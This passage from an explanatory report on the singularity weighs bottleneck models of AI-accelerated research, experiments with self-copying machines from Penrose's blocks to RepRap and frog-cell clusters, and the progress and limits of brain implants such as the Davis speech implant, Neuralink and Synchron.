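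Bottlenecks can also ease gradually. If the share of work that still needs people halves every year, the ceiling on the overall speed-up doubles every year. In Davidson and colleagues' model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats the effect of AI on any field as depending mainly on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The table varies the first two and keeps the third fixed.

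Changing the third makes a large difference. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With two equally important tasks, making one infinitely fast multiplies output by 2^(σ/(1−σ)) if σ is below 1. Output rises by only 19 percent at σ = 0.2, doubles at σ = 0.5 (the harmonic mean), and rises 16-fold at σ = 0.8 and 512-fold at σ = 0.9. If σ is 1 or more, output has no upper limit.

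### Measuring what decides the outcome

Nobody has measured these quantities accurately enough to settle the matter. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson drew on estimates of research returns by Ege Erdil and colleagues, in which a value above 1 means that progress would accelerate once AI did the research. A reader found that the paper misstated one 90 percent confidence interval, and its author agreed that the correct range is 0.82 to 2.42, which is consistent with either a slowdown or an explosion. Such estimates also come from fields where people did the research, so they may not hold when AI does it.

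Observing growth for longer may not show whether it will become infinite. In the table for the growth equation, growth with e = 0.1, which eventually becomes infinite, differs from exponential growth by only about 5 percent after 50 years. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited range, because returns can rise or fall later. For instance, growth of 10, 20 and then 30 percent in successive months is faster than exponential, but it would never produce a true singularity if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month.

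The choice of measure can also mislead. For example, the average time an AI system works before making a mistake becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes at the tasks being measured, even though its success rate has only reached 100 percent. The system might still be unable to learn new skills or have original ideas. Ord gives the same warning about a widely used measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete, from the evaluation group METR.

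Generation time is easier to measure than intelligence, because a company can record how long it takes to design and train each new model. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

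## Self-copying machines that have been built

A self-copying machine's generation time is how long it takes to build one copy. The fastest robots so far take two or three minutes, while NASA's team allowed its lunar factory a year. The robots are this fast because people supply them with finished parts.

*RepRap*, a 2009 account of a self-copying printer by Jones, Haufe and colleagues, divides self-copying into two jobs. Self-assembly means putting parts together into a copy, and self-manufacturing means making the parts from raw materials. The paper calls a machine that does both without help autotrophic, biologists' term for organisms, such as plants, that live on inorganic matter. Nobody has built one. Most self-copying machines only assemble copies from existing parts, and some need help even with that.

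### Blocks that copy when shaken

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, a physicist, built the first known physical self-copier in 1957. In *Machine Is Designed to Reproduce Itself*, Penrose (1959) wrote that people might put a machine that can build itself in the same class as perpetual motion. He wanted to build a self-copying machine from the simplest possible units, without ready-made components such as wheels or photoelectric cells.

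Freitas and Merkle describe the first version of Lionel Penrose's self-copying blocks. Wooden blocks of two shapes, A and B, sit on a track where they can slide but not pass each other. When the track is shaken, loose blocks collide but never hook together. If the track also holds a linked pair, AB, the blocks that hit it tilt and link up into more AB pairs. A BA pair likewise produces only BA pairs. The first pair therefore passes on one piece of information, the order of its two blocks.

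In a later version, the seed is two units joined by two hooks. When a third unit joins, it opens one hook and sets a catch that lets only one more unit in. The fourth unit opens the other hook, and the group splits into two pairs like the original. Each pair can repeat the process until the loose units run out. People supply every unit, the first seed and the shaking. The mathematician Edward Moore built his own set of the basic blocks and reported in 1962 that it worked reasonably well.

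Homer Jacobson, a chemist in New York, did something similar in 1958 with a model railway. *From Idea to Reality* describes his system, in which a two-car train on a siding detected passing cars and switched the points to divert one of each kind onto the next siding, where they formed another two-car train. Jacobson saw the weakness of such models, writing that "living beings are complex assemblies of simple parts", whereas the models are simple assemblies of complex parts. Most of the robots that followed have the same weakness.

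### Robots that join ready-made modules

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), from Columbia University, describes a bar-shaped module that extends from 28 to 43 centimeters and has a magnetic connector at each end. A single bar can only crawl forward and backward. The paper uses "robot metabolism" to mean that robots grow or repair themselves by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots, with energy as the only other outside help.

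In the main experiment, three bars joined into a triangle and three into a star. The triangle attached itself to the star. The combined shape then crawled off a ledge and folded against an obstacle into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a gentle slope.

The bars moved themselves, but a person at a keyboard controlled them in every physical experiment. The team adjusted the course over 37 attempts while the operator learned the controls, and the first fold succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. In 2,000 simulated 20-minute runs with random commands, the flat six-bar shape formed in 44 percent and the tetrahedron in none. Wyder and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the bars could grow by acting at random, given enough time. The simulation doesn't establish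 this, because a result of no tetrahedrons in 2,000 runs is compatible with a chance as high as one in 1,000 per run or with no chance at all.

The team came closest to copying when a seven-bar robot stood on a raised platform, reached down through a slot with its walking stick and lifted a flat shape by one joint. The bars below then shuffled together into a tetrahedron, and the whole process took about ten minutes. The team explored different setups in 61 trials, and the final setup produced three tetrahedrons in ten attempts. The new robot was not yet a copy, because it had six bars and its helper had seven, although the earlier experiment shows how it could pick up the missing bar. None of the new robots went on to build another. Each bar contains motors, batteries and electronics that the robots cannot make, and the materials for each one cost more than $200.

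A team at Cornell University built a robot that copied itself without an operator. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes the robot, which is made of cubes about 10 centimeters wide that can swivel and grip one another with electromagnets. According to the university's release, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), a stack of four cubes bends over and sets its top cube on the table, then fetches more cubes from "feeding stations" and adds them to the new stack. Because the robot cannot reach over another of its own height, the unfinished copy helps by standing itself up. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that copying took two and a half minutes. People loaded the feeding stations, and the table supplied the power. The university's release describes one round of copying.

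Each copy uses four new cubes, and the people who made the cubes have already put the complete program in each one, so the parent passes on no instructions. By contrast, von Neumann's machine duplicates its own tape, and even Penrose's wooden blocks pass on their order. Hod Lipson, who ran the Cornell laboratory and later worked on the Columbia robots, regards self-replication as a matter of degree that depends on the surroundings. He and a colleague pointed out that rabbits replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space. The Cornell robot can replicate only on a powered table that someone restocks with cubes.

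In 2003, a robot at Johns Hopkins University copied itself slightly faster, in 135 seconds, using finished subassemblies and three assembly stations that people had provided. Freitas and Merkle report that its builders defined self-replication as assembling an exact copy of a robot from passive components. By this definition, it doesn't matter who makes the components.

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on the different problem of using parts that may arrive in any order. *Machines making other machines* (2005) describes small robotic blocks that copied a particular sequence using blocks that arrived at random, much as a cell copies DNA using drifting molecules.

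Later work at MIT uses the same blocks for robots and for the structures they build. As a structure grows, small robots spend more time traveling across it, so making more robots, or bigger ones, along the way may help. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) presented a system designed to do both. MIT News reported at the time that a fully autonomous version was still years away.

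*Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2025) describes a newer MIT robot that walks like an inchworm over the lattice it is building and can pass a block to another robot. Its modules carry circuit boards that can melt solder to make a mechanical and an electrical connection at once. The designers intend robots to eventually assemble other robots this way. In *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026), a workshop report from September, the center's director, Neil Gershenfeld, lists self-reproducing robots among his current projects, which shows that the work continues but not that it has succeeded.

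### Factories where robots make robots

Industrial robots have helped make other robots for decades. Freitas and Merkle describe a $38 million plant that the Japanese company Fanuc opened in January 1981, where robots made robots and nobody was present for one or two of the three daily shifts. Fanuc expected the plant, with 100 supervisory staff, to produce about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year, and, with 200, to produce $300 million worth a year within five years. But the plant failed commercially and eventually closed.

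Fanuc tried again in April 1998 with a new plant, where a two-armed robot with a vision sensor and six force sensors assembled smaller robots, and an automated warehouse system handled larger ones. Freitas and Merkle call these robots self-replicating, "given parts", which is a large condition because a robot's chips, motors and bearings have long supply chains of their own. In 2004 they noted that people still did most of the wiring and sensor fitting by hand, and that engineers had to develop and debug most robotic assembly processes separately for each product.

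Automating the last factory in the chain may therefore save little human labor. If a robot takes 100 hours of human work, 10 in final assembly and 90 in mines, foundries, chip plants and other suppliers, automating final assembly saves at most 10 hours.

| What robots take over | Human hours left per robot | Robots the same workforce can make |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1 |
| All final assembly | 90 | 1.1 times as many |
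| All final assembly and half the suppliers' work | 45 | 2.2 times as many |
| All final assembly and 90 percent of the suppliers' work | 9 | 11 times as many |

A company could truthfully announce that robots do all the assembly in its robot factory even if human labor still limited production almost as much as before. Planned capacity is even weaker evidence, as Fanuc's first plant shows.

Another approach is to keep the human workers but make more of the equipment on site. The company Science Network designed an assembly plant that could supposedly make more than 700 kinds of small factory, most of which would fit in shipping containers. Some of these would make machine tools, ball bearings or electrical generators. Freitas and Merkle thought the plant could plausibly make everything needed for a second one, but they found nothing published on whether it could.

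### A printer that makes some of its own parts

RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at Bath University in England, also leaves assembly to people. Its 3D printer melts plastic filament and lays it down in layers. Bowyer reasoned that machines are accurate and tireless but clumsy, whereas people are dexterous. He compared the arrangement to clover and bees, because people assemble the next printer and in return the printer makes useful objects for them.

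The team built the first production model in May 2007, using plastic parts made by a commercial machine. That printer made all the plastic parts for a second one except a belt tensioner, which the second printer made for itself in about 20 minutes on May 29, 2008. The second printer worked as well as the first. Errors need not accumulate over the generations, because people can adjust each new machine. A full set of plastic parts had a volume of 1.2 liters and would take roughly 60 to 80 hours to print at the speeds Jones and colleagues give, not counting assembly.

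The printer made 48 percent of its own parts excluding nuts, bolts and washers, but only 13 percent including them. Neither number is a good measure of independence. Jones and colleagues pointed out that people could glue the parts together instead of bolting them, which would raise the 13 percent considerably without enabling the printer to make anything new. Counting parts also gives a motor the same weight as a plastic bracket, and the printer made none of its motors, electronics or steel rods. The next model made a slightly smaller share of its own parts, 46 percent without fasteners, but its materials cost €350 instead of €500. The lower cost probably matters more to people who want a printer at home.

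There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008 and about 2,500 machines based on the design by October 2009. The number doubled roughly every two months, faster than almost any industry grows. But Jones and colleagues could not tell how many had been made by other RepRaps, because companies were also selling laser-cut versions. The spread also relied on suppliers, who had sold at least 2,000 electronics kits. A machine with low closure can thus multiply quickly while it needs only a tiny share of the world's motors and chips.

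*More Recent Developments*, a survey of work on self-copying machines up to about 2020, reports that 3D printers still could not make a complete robot, including its electronics, motors and power source, without help.

### Frog cells that gather other frog cells

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, used living cells instead of plastic and metal. They took stem cells from early frog embryos and left them in salt water, where they formed balls of about 3,000 cells and grew tiny beating hairs that let the balls swim. Such clusters are often called xenobots, after the frog's scientific name, *Xenopus*.

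The team put 12 balls into a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and the larger piles developed into new swimming balls over five days. The team then moved these to a fresh dish with more loose cells. Each round took about a week. No new balls formed in dishes without swimmers.

In four of the five trials, copying stopped after one generation, and in the fifth it stopped after two. The offspring were smaller each time, until they were too small to swim. To prolong the process, the team used a computer program to test many body shapes in simulation, then sculpted real cells into one of the best, a C shape. In three trials, the C-shaped clusters produced three generations on average and four at most.

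However, the C-shaped clusters produced ordinary balls, which lacked the shape that had made their parents better at copying, so people would have to sculpt every improved parent. This process can multiply clusters, but it does not escalate, because improvements do not accumulate from one generation to the next.

Kriegman and colleagues suggested that self-copying swarms could do exponentially growing amounts of useful work. In their simulation, clusters that bumped into loose wires sometimes completed electrical circuits, and the number of lights they switched on grew with the square of time. Growth at that rate would eventually overtake any fixed number of ordinary robots, but it is much slower than exponential growth.

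Frog cells repair themselves and carry their own energy, which none of the robots can do. But like the Cornell robot, the clusters do not make their own parts. Their cells came from frog embryos and ran on energy that the mother had stored in the egg, and the clusters fell apart after 10 to 14 days. In *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Kriegman explained that they chose living cells because it is hard to bring inanimate objects to life, a problem that this choice avoids but does not solve.

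### From prepared modules to raw material

The main experiments differ most in what people supplied and what work they left for themselves.

| Machine | What people supplied | What people did during copying | Time per copy | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's blocks | Shaped blocks and a linked seed | Shook them | Depends on the shaking | Until the blocks run out |
| Columbia's bars | Motorized bars with batteries | Steered them | About 10 minutes | No complete copy |
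| Cornell's cubes | Motorized, programmed cubes and power | Restocked the feeding stations | 2.5 minutes | One in the university's account |
| RepRap | Filament, motors, electronics, rods and fasteners | Assembled the printer | 60–80 hours of printing, plus assembly | At least one |
| Frog-cell clusters | Living cells | Moved offspring to fresh dishes | About a week | One or two, or up to four from sculpted parents |

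The copying times are not comparable because the machines start with different parts. A robot that joins modules, like Cornell's, repeats a few motions, such as gripping, placing and letting go. Doing this faster would not bring it closer to copying itself from ore. It would also have to separate and purify materials, cast and cut metal, wind motors and make chips.

Moore proposed the harder kind of machine in 1956. His "artificial living plant" would take materials from air, water and soil, refine them with solar energy, make parts and assemble a copy of itself. He expected the chemical engineering to be the hardest problem and thought the project might, at best, take five to ten years and cost $50 million to $70 million. Nobody has built one in the seventy years since. His economic test was that the machines must multiply faster than money grows at compound interest. At 5 percent interest,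 money doubles in about 14 years, so even a slow self-copier could pass if its upkeep were cheap.

Living cells prove that a physical system can copy itself from raw material. Some bacteria make all their own parts from simple chemicals. This is much weaker evidence that engineers can build such a system, because cells evolved over billions of years and nobody had to understand how they worked.

Cells also owe some of their speed to their small size, because molecules drift across a bacterium in a fraction of a second, whereas a factory has to haul its ore. Jones and colleagues observed that almost every species relies on others, apart from a few microbes that live in essentially mineral surroundings, and asked why machines on Earth should be self-sufficient when that strategy has nearly disappeared in nature. A robot economy would probably look more like an ecosystem of specialized machines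 than a single machine that makes everything.

Human industry also copies itself. Jones and colleagues describe all of engineering as one vast reproducer that copies itself with people's help. Bacteria copy themselves without people, but they don't make motors or chips. No existing system makes those without people, although no known law of physics forbids it. A robot economy would have to replace the workers, and the experiments with blocks, cubes and frog cells are weak evidence about how soon that could happen. A steady fall in the human hours needed to make each new robot, including hours worked by suppliers, would be much better evidence.

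## Brain implants in human trials

Unlike robots that build robots, brain implants are meant to change people themselves. One of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence was a link between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman. Kurzweil has long predicted that microscopic robots inside the brain will connect the cortex, the outer layer that handles perception, movement and reasoning, to much larger computers elsewhere. Either device would have to add to what a healthy brain can do. The implants now in human trials replace part of what people who are paralyzed or have trouble speaking have lost.

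### From electrode to word

One of the best-documented implants belongs to a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He received it in 2023, at the age of 45, in a trial run by a team at the University of California, Davis, and others. According to Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, it turns his attempts to speak into text in five steps:

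1. Four small arrays in the cortex, with 64 electrodes each, measure voltage 30,000 times a second, for a total of about 7.7 million measurements per second.
2. Software counts the sudden spikes that nerve cells produce when they fire and measures the strength of the signal. This gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
3. A neural network turns these numbers into probabilities for silence and the 39 speech sounds of American English, with an update every 80 milliseconds.
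4. Language models work out the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice that resembles the man's former one can read them aloud.

The participant has to try to speak because the electrodes are in the brain area that controls the speech muscles. The decoder picks up commands to the lips, tongue and throat, which differ from thoughts he doesn't intend to voice. The signals drift from day to day, so the software keeps retraining itself on sentences he has confirmed.

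Language models make the output fluent, which can hide mistakes. In *From Neurons to Conversation*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn of a trade-off between fluency and faithfulness to the brain's signals. The Davis participant rated one grammatical sentence, about a man creating a video game for killer whales, as only "mostly correct".

The kind of electrode limits what a decoder can do. Electrodes that penetrate the cortex can record single nerve cells. Those on its surface record the combined activity of many cells over a wider area. A third kind sits inside a blood vessel, so surgeons do not have to open the skull, but its signals are weaker and less specific.

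To send signals into the brain, engineers have to produce a pattern that the brain can interpret, and current from one electrode excites many nearby cells at once. A decoder that reads brain signals only has to learn which patterns go with which words, and the user can correct it. The blog Live in the Future describes a study from July 2026 in which Charles Greenspon, Robert Gaunt and their team stimulated the touch area of the cortex in five people with spinal cord injuries. The volunteers received 168 million pulses over a combined 27 years with the implants and had no serious adverse events.

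That is encouraging, but zero events in 27 years is compatible with a true rate of about one every nine years. The 168 million pulses also amount to only less than 500 hours of stimulation through a single electrode at 100 pulses per second, a common rate in such experiments. The study concerned the safety of electrical pulses in the touch area, which is far from delivering a fact or a skill.

### Two decades of trials

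Early trials aimed at simple control. According to *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, the first person received a 96-electrode BrainGate array in 2004. The four people in the pilot trial used their implants to control devices such as a cursor or a robotic brace. In 2021, a team led by Francis Willett decoded a paralyzed man's imagined handwriting at 90 characters, or about 18 words, a minute.

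Decoding speech proved faster. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), another review, lists a 2023 trial in which a participant with electrodes on the surface of the brain reached 78 words a minute, but the vocabulary was only 1,024 words and the system got about one word in four wrong. A later system with 256 electrodes in the cortex produced a voice directly, without first producing text, and the delay was a few hundredths of a second at most. Listeners choosing among six sentences picked the right one 94 percent of the time, but those who wrote down what they heard typically got 44 percent of the words wrong.

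The Davis participant's results are the strongest so far for everyday use. In less than two years, he used the implant for more than 3,800 hours at home and communicated 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. He also kept a full-time job. Before the implant, he managed fewer than seven words a minute, either through people trained to understand him or by typing with a head-controlled mouse.

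Card and colleagues report 99.2 percent word accuracy in tests where a participant repeated prompted sentences. Accuracy exceeded 99 percent when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute, not at the speed of 56 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which tired him less, accuracy was 96.5 percent at about 50 words a minute. In his own conversations, he rated 53 percent of sentences as exactly right when first decoded, corrected another 13 percent and called 26 percent mostly correct. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, so if errors were independent, 53 percent would correspond to about 94 percent accuracy per word. The 53 percent figure includes months with older decoders.

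Nordmann objected to workshop minutes that projected communication near the speed of natural speech by about 2020. That date was too early, since the Davis results are still slower than normal conversation, which runs at about 140 words a minute, but they are much closer to the projection than the spelling systems of 2006 were. Nordmann's other point still holds, because decoding attempted speech is not the same as transmitting thoughts.

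Researchers usually score cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. The user clicks on squares in a grid, and a correct click counts for more when the grid has more squares. On a 14-by-14 grid, each correct click is worth about 7.6 bits. The Davis participant scored 2.9 bits per second, or about one correct selection every 2.6 seconds after subtracting errors.

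Neuralink, a company co-founded by Elon Musk, reports much higher scores. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the cortex. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), 21 people had the implant by January 2026, and several had exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people typically achieve with a mouse. Users also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and the company aims for 140 words a minute in a separate speech trial. These are Neuralink's own figures for its best users, whereas Card and colleagues published a long, detailed record of one man. In October 2025, PYMNTS (2025) relayed a report that Neuralink had submitted its first human study, covering three patients, to a medical journal.

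The company Synchron accepted a weaker signal in exchange for a safer operation. Its Stentrode carries 16 electrodes on a mesh tube, which doctors thread through the jugular vein into a large vein beside the motor cortex. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports that all six participants in an American trial could use it for tasks such as moving a cursor and clicking.

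Paradromics, a Texas company, is at an earlier stage of human trials. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that its first long-term user, a woman in her 60s who received the implant in June, had spoken freely through it and talked to her grandchildren by phone. The company quoted two sentences that the system decoded without error, and it also found distinct patterns for speech that the user imagined but did not try to voice.

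In March 2025, a team in Shanghai implanted flexible electrodes in a man who had lost all four limbs, and he later used them to play chess and racing games. Elsewhere, a participant with a dense sheet of electrodes on the surface of the brain reached 4.15 bits per second during a 12-day experiment, according to *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding*.

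| Implant | Electrodes | People | Reported performance | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate pilot | 96 in the cortex | 4 | Control of a cursor and other devices | From 2004 |
| 2023 speech trial | On the surface | 1 | 78 words a minute, 25.5% of words wrong | Median over 249 test sentences |
| Davis participant | 256 in the cortex | 1 | 56 words a minute in daily use; over 99% accuracy at 31 words a minute in tests | Almost 2 years |
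| Neuralink | 1,024 in the cortex | More than 30 | Over 10 bits per second; 40 words a minute | From January 2024 |
| Synchron | 16 in a vein | 6 | Pointing and clicking | 1 year |
| Paradromics | In the cortex | 1 | Free conversation | From June 2026 |

### Surgery, wear and approval

In the best-known complication, many of the threads in Neuralink's first patient slipped out of place after surgery. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, a page on a fan site, reports that he still set a personal record of 9.51 bits per second on the 133rd day, with only 15 percent of the electrodes (about 150) working, so better software had made up for many of the lost electrodes. According to Live in the Future, the second patient had no such problem after the company changed the surgery.

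Small trials can reveal only common complications. None of the six patients in Synchron's trial had a serious adverse event linked to the device that affected the brain or blood vessels. But even if 39 percent of all patients would have such an event within a year, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none among six. Neuralink's first trial should eventually provide better evidence because the company plans to record adverse events for up to six years, according to the trial's registry entry as reproduced on the website Syfrah.

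Electrodes may wear out, or scar tissue may form around them. In the Davis participant, more than 90 percent of the electrodes still picked up firing nerve cells 19 months after surgery. One person with ALS used a simpler implant at home for around seven years, according to *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*. Paradromics (2026) reported in October that electrodes like those in its implant had recorded stably for over four years in two sheep. *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* explains that surface electrodes may age better because they average signals from many cells and depend less on any one.

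How long an implant lasts matters more for enhancement than for medicine. A healthy 30-year-old who wanted an implant until age 80 would need eight operations if each device lasted seven years. If each operation had a 1 percent chance of serious harm (an arbitrary figure), the total risk would be about 8 percent. Someone who can't speak may reasonably accept that risk, but a healthy person would need a large benefit to justify it.

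American regulators have not approved any of these implants for general sale as a permanent communication device. On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which is intended to supply the main evidence for approval, in people with ALS. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant. Paradromics has FDA permission for an earlier-stage trial, which tests whether its device is feasible.

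The number of users has grown more slowly than Neuralink hoped. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics* compares the number of operations with plans the company showed investors, as a journalist described them in 2023. The plans called for implants in 38 people by the end of 2025 and 117 by the end of 2026. The actual number was 19 at the end of 2025 and a little over 30 in late November 2026.

### Vinge's two yardsticks

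The fastest people who control a cursor with a brain implant reach roughly 10 bits per second. Vinge thought 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, and he expected about a million from the optic nerve.

Speech is harder to measure in bits because some words are more predictable than others. Treating all 125,000 words in the vocabulary as equally likely gives an upper limit of about 17 bits per word. At 56 words a minute, the Davis participant then communicates at most 16 bits per second. English is predictable enough that each letter carries only about one bit, so about 5 bits per second is more realistic. Even at 140 words a minute, the upper limit would be only 40 bits per second. This man talks with his family and does his job at a small fraction of Vinge's first yardstick, so it seems higher than patients need.

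A Paradromics implant has passed 100 bits per second, but in sheep. The company developed a test called *SONIC*, in which researchers play rapid sequences of tones to a sheep, record from the hearing area of its brain and measure how well software can identify the tones from the recording. Software that correctly identified one of 32 possible tones (5 bits) 40 times a second would score 200 bits per second. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026), in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, report a score above 200 and estimate scores of about 10 for surface electrodes and 1 for electrodes in blood vessels.

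The sheep did not choose the tones, though, so the test measures how much an implant can detect about a sound. A person might be unable to send messages at that rate, and Paradromics cautions against expecting the result to carry over directly to other uses. But the test does show that the electrodes need not limit a link to 10 bits per second.

Raw data rates can mislead. In 2020, Paradromics demonstrated a recording system with more than 65,500 channels that could carry 26 gigabits per second, according to TechNewsLit. That is 26,000 times Vinge's figure for the optic nerve, but most of those bits described voltages and noise. Similarly, the Davis implant takes 7.7 million measurements to produce about one word.

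### Restoring an ability and exceeding it

Some Neuralink users have beaten the typical range for a mouse at moving a cursor, but their scores are not good evidence of enhancement. The comparison is between the best of a small group, who practice a great deal, and ordinary mouse users. It also covers only one task, and moving a cursor faster does not make anyone a better thinker.

The Davis participant's results suggest that a cheaper device can easily compete with an implant. On a 6-by-6 grid with large squares, he scored 1.7 bits per second with the implant and 2.6 with an eye tracker. With smaller squares, he scored 2.9 with the implant and 0.8 with the eye tracker. He used both, usually choosing menu items with his eyes and keeping the implant's cursor for his own computer.

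Memory implants come closer to enhancement. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories, in people who already had electrodes there for epilepsy treatment. Stimulation based on each person's own patterns of activity improved their scores on memory tests by 35 to 37 percent over their scores without it. The study shows that stimulating the brain can improve a mental ability as well as produce a sensation. It does not show that anyone exceeded the normal range, because epilepsy often damages memory and participants were compared only with themselves.

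None of the trials has shown a healthy person gaining a mental ability beyond the normal range. Such a result would also have to hold up outside the laboratory and exceed what the same person could do with a phone. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels for future systems: commands, language, meaning, scenarios, and two-way exchange between minds and machines. Today's implants have reached the first two levels, while the exchange that Vinge and Kurzweil describe is the fifth.

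In September 2026, Kurzweil joined Subsense, a startup trying to connect brains to computers without surgery, as an adviser. He said at the announcement that the ultimate goal was to merge the smartphone with the brain. According to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026), the company wants people to inhale tiny charged particles, which would pass from the nose into the brain. A cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles to stimulate nerve cells or read their activity.

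The evidence for this is far weaker than for implants. Subsense has raised $27 million and is testing parts of the technology separately, some of them in mice. The cap it showed was a non-working mock-up. Subsense's particles are much simpler than Kurzweil's robots, which would have to navigate, compute and communicate. Even if the particles succeeded as a medical device, most of his proposal would remain undemonstrated.

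### How long until an implant reaches 1 percent of the brain?

In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of nerve cells researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. A simple projection shows what this pace would mean. Suppose that a Kurzweil-style link must reach 1 percent of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, or 860 million, and that today's best human implant reaches 1,000. The number of doublings is

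log₂(860,000,000 / 1,000) ≈ 19.7

At 7.4 years each, they would take 146 years. If the doubling time fell to two years, they would take 39.

Human implants offer a rough check on the trend. BrainGate began with 96 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first patient received 1,024 in January 2024. That is 3.4 doublings in 20 years, or one every 5.9 years. Two devices are too few to establish a trend, and the number of electrodes is not the number of nerve cells recorded, but this doubling time is closer to Stevenson and Kording's figure than to two years.

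| Target | Doublings from 1,000 | At 7.4 years each | At 5.9 years each | At 2 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million nerve cells | 10.0 | 74 years | 59 years | 20 years |
| 860 million (1 percent) | 19.7 | 146 years | 116 years | 39 years |
| 86 billion (all) | 26.4 | 195 years | 156 years | 53 years |

Animal experiments have moved faster than human trials. By 2021, researchers at Rockefeller University could use a microscope to record up to about a million nerve cells in a mouse that had been genetically modified so that its nerve cells glowed when active. The method needs a window in the skull, and light cannot reach deep into a human brain, so it is unlikely to work as an implant. A device's channel count can also be much higher than the number of cells it records. The Paradromics system from 2020 had 65,500 channels, but in rats it recorded 791 nerve cells through 1,300 wires.

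The target of 1 percent is arbitrary too. The Davis participant speaks with only 256 electrodes, and a useful enhancement might need a few thousand in the right place. But engineers who could reach 860 million cells would still have to work out what to write to them. Vinge likewise warned in 1993 that just putting a grid of high-bandwidth receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it".

More electrodes also bring diminishing returns. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes the relationship between decoding performance and the number of electrodes as log-linear, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Suppose an implant with 1,000 electrodes carried 10 bits per second and every doubling added one more bit per second. An implant with 860 million electrodes would then carry about 30 bits per second, less than a third of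 Vinge's lower yardstick. The relationship comes from implants with far fewer electrodes and may not hold at that scale, but it shows how exponential growth in electrodes can produce only steady growth in performance.

### Would a faster link make anyone more intelligent?

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that healthy people have little reason to want an implant. Surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and people can already use computers outside the body through their eyes, ears, hands and speech. The eye alone sends the brain around 10 million bits per second. The brain is slower at interpreting this data than receiving it, so sending more would not help much unless the brain areas that interpret it also improved. He also doubted that people could download knowledge, because each brain stores ideas in its own way, with no common format.

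Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology later estimated that human behavioral output runs at about 10 bits per second across tasks as different as typing, playing video games and solving puzzles. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters per second, and each character carries roughly one bit. They predicted that Musk would communicate with a computer at this rate even through an implant, so he might as well use a telephone. Neuralink's best scores are consistent with their estimate. The first patient reached 9.5 bits per second with 15 percent of his electrodes, and 18 months later the company reported scores of just over 10.

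Kurzweil replies that phones and other external devices slow people's access to AI. They do, but an implant may save little time. Asking a 20-word question aloud takes about eight seconds, and reading a 250-word answer takes about a minute. An implant that sent the question instantly would save about 12 percent of the total time. To save much more, it would have to speed up comprehension, and nobody has shown that an implant can do this.

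A better reply is that 10 bits per second measures only deliberate choices. Paradromics' *Give 'Em Something to Talk About* suggests that designing implants around this limit would sacrifice much of what makes life worth living. Tone of voice and timing matter in conversation, but a word count omits them. This is a good reason to build faster implants for people who have lost their speech, but a weak reason for healthy people, who can already speak, to get one.

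The most important reply for the singularity is that an implant might add memory or processing that the brain uses directly, without putting anything into words, rather than work as a faster keyboard. If so, the limit of 10 bits per second on behavior would not settle the question, because the implant would do its work before the user speaks or acts. Hampson's memory experiment makes this a little more plausible. But his stimulation helped an existing part of the brain do its usual job, and attaching a new part that the brain would learn to use is much harder.

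Vinge saw this difficulty and suggested placing the electrodes while the brain is still forming, so that it could grow around them. He proposed trying this in animal embryos and expected no success in the first years. With people, it would take decades to find out whether the resulting adults were more intelligent, and none of them could have consented to the operation.

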